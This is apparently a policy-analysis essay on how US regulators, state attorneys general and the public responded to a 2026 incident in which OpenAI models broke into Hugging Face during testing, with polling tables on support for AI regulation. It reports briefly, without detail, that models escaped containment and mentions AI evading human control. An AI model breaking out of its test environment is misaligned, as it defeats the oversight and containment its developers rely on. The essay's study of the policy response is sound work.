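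| Investigation of OpenAI by a coalition of state attorneys general | Known by 12 June | Yes |
| Draft of the Great American AI Act | Introduced by 22 July | Almost certainly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July | Almost certainly |
| FTC investigation of AI companies | Announced 30 September | Yes |
| Letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | No |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | Announced 24 August | No |
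| AI companies' pledge at the White House | 29 September | Unclear |
| Federal order to report incidents immediately | October | No |

Illinois's legislature had almost certainly passed SB 315, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI, before the public heard of the break-in, since its regular session normally ends at the end of May. The incident could at most have affected the governor's decision to sign the bill, which came in the same month as the disclosure.

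The FTC's investigation is a less obvious case. It became public ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but Walker reports that it began before the disclosure. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) dates its launch to "earlier this year", and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates it to "this summer". Together, these accounts suggest that it began in June or the first three weeks of July.

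The incidents may still have changed the investigation. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The demands covered security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies. The investigation's original scope is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the questions about incidents were added later.

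The federal government's change of attitude also began before July. Kahn and Forlini trace it to the alarm in April over Anthropic's Mythos model. Financial regulators shared that alarm. In June, President Trump ordered a classified process for evaluating what advanced models could do in a cyberattack, and invited companies to give the government access to models 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later broke into Hugging Face.

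These officials reacted to evidence of what a model could do, when there were no victims and the public was paying little attention. That fits poorly with the idea that policymakers only follow public alarm. They may have felt dread themselves, or they may simply have expected large losses from attacks on banks and government networks, which it is their job to prevent. Either would have led to the same decision, so we cannot tell from the record which is right.

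### Officials who did react to the incident

The state attorneys general provide the clearest evidence that the Hugging Face incident itself moved officials. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of test until it could show it was able to contain the models. They also wanted protection for employees who report dangerous conduct.

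Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then went further. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he announced a subpoena and called the incident an "AI lab leak". He said it had shown that Americans' "worst fears about artificial intelligence are not just theoretical". The incident therefore had high signal value for Marshall, or at least he presented it that way.

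Polls had not found any rise in public concern when the 15 attorneys general wrote their letter. All 15 were Republicans, although Republican voters tended to worry less about AI than Democrats did. The attorneys general may have expected voters to become alarmed, or they may have been alarmed themselves.

Officials' institutional roles probably shaped their response. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke a law against deceptive trade practices, which legislators did not write with escaping AI models in mind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the company was already cooperating with another investigation by state attorneys general, as a spokesperson confirmed on 12 June. Marshall's statement also mentions the need to support innovation and keep America competitive, so even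 an official who was frightened, or wanted to sound frightened, had other interests to consider.

The White House moved more slowly. It did not respond to the Washington Examiner's request for comment the day after the disclosure. On 29 September, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, but Walker reports that its rules resembled what they were already doing. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The administration was therefore encouraging self-regulation and investigating the same companies in the same week.

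A stricter measure followed in October, after Anthropic's allegedly fraudulent use of government systems. Curi reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that Ferguson co-chairs, ordered AI companies to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them. The order could reflect alarm that had built up over a series of disclosures, but the incident that prompted it also affected the government's own systems, which it has an obvious interest in protecting.

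Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini in July that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation on its own, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments". The record since then fits a series of such moments better than a single focusing event. Because there were several incidents, nobody can calculate how much each contributed.

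### China and the slowdown

Officials and the public differ most clearly over how fast AI should be developed. In a September Quinnipiac University poll with four options, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Trump opposed a slowdown because it could give China an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

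This gap may exist because few voters choose a candidate based on AI, as polls before the midterm elections suggested. If so, a president can resist a popular demand without losing many votes, especially when supporters care more about competition with China.

Most of the public also cares about that competition. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 American adults rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems and of American leadership in AI, each from 1 to 10. Seventy-eight percent rated monitoring 6 or higher, and 72 percent rated American leadership 6 or higher, so at least half considered both important.

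AP-NORC found a larger difference between the aims. Slightly under half of Americans thought it highly important to compete with China, far fewer than wanted AI kept under human control. Trump gives more weight to the competition than most Americans do. A rival country controlling powerful AI can also be a frightening prospect, so he isn't necessarily ignoring fear in favour of interests. He may perceive risk in much the same way as the public but be more concerned about a different danger.

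### Does dread explain support for regulation?

Prediction 5 was that support for regulation follows dread more than expected harm. Quinnipiac's September poll seems at first to support it, because 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival and 86 percent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, with only 9 percent opposed. In addition, 91 percent thought it important to establish guardrails for AI.

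But support is too widespread for fear of extinction to explain much of it. At least 13 percent of Americans supported the standards without being concerned about human survival. The 38 percent who were very concerned cannot account for most of the support either. Even if they all supported the standards, at least 77 percent of everyone else did too (48 ÷ 62), so support was at most about 23 points higher among the very concerned.

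The September results also do not show that the incidents created this support. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that offered 1,007 likely voters several pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June, six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

| Policy | Chose it | Alternative | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
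| Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful AI | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Required government review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |

Support for a ban tripled when the only alternative was no regulation. Many people who chose the ban probably did not want one as such, so the 63 percent is a poor measure of how strict they would like the law to be. Wording also affected support, which ranged across eight questions about federal oversight from 59 percent for national security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards. The question about mandatory standards explicitly described them as preventing two dreaded outcomes, people using AI to make biological weapons and AI evading human control.

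The institute researches AI policy and recruited respondents from opt-in panels, so its exact figures should be treated with caution. Its results by age, for example, conflict with AP-NORC's. In the institute's poll, only 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Younger voters in the institute's poll were also less likely to want required review (50 percent, against 65 percent overall). This fits the prediction if concern reflects dread, but the support is weak because the age pattern depends on who answered an online survey.

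Expected harm remains a plausible alternative explanation because it predicted support for restrictions well in the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. The recent polls do not measure it separately from dread.

Prediction 5 is therefore still unresolved, and questions that almost everyone answers the same way will not settle it. Quinnipiac's question about pace is more promising because it separates people who want to stop from those who only want to slow down. If dread matters most, these two groups should differ in dread even when they expect AI to do the same amount of harm.
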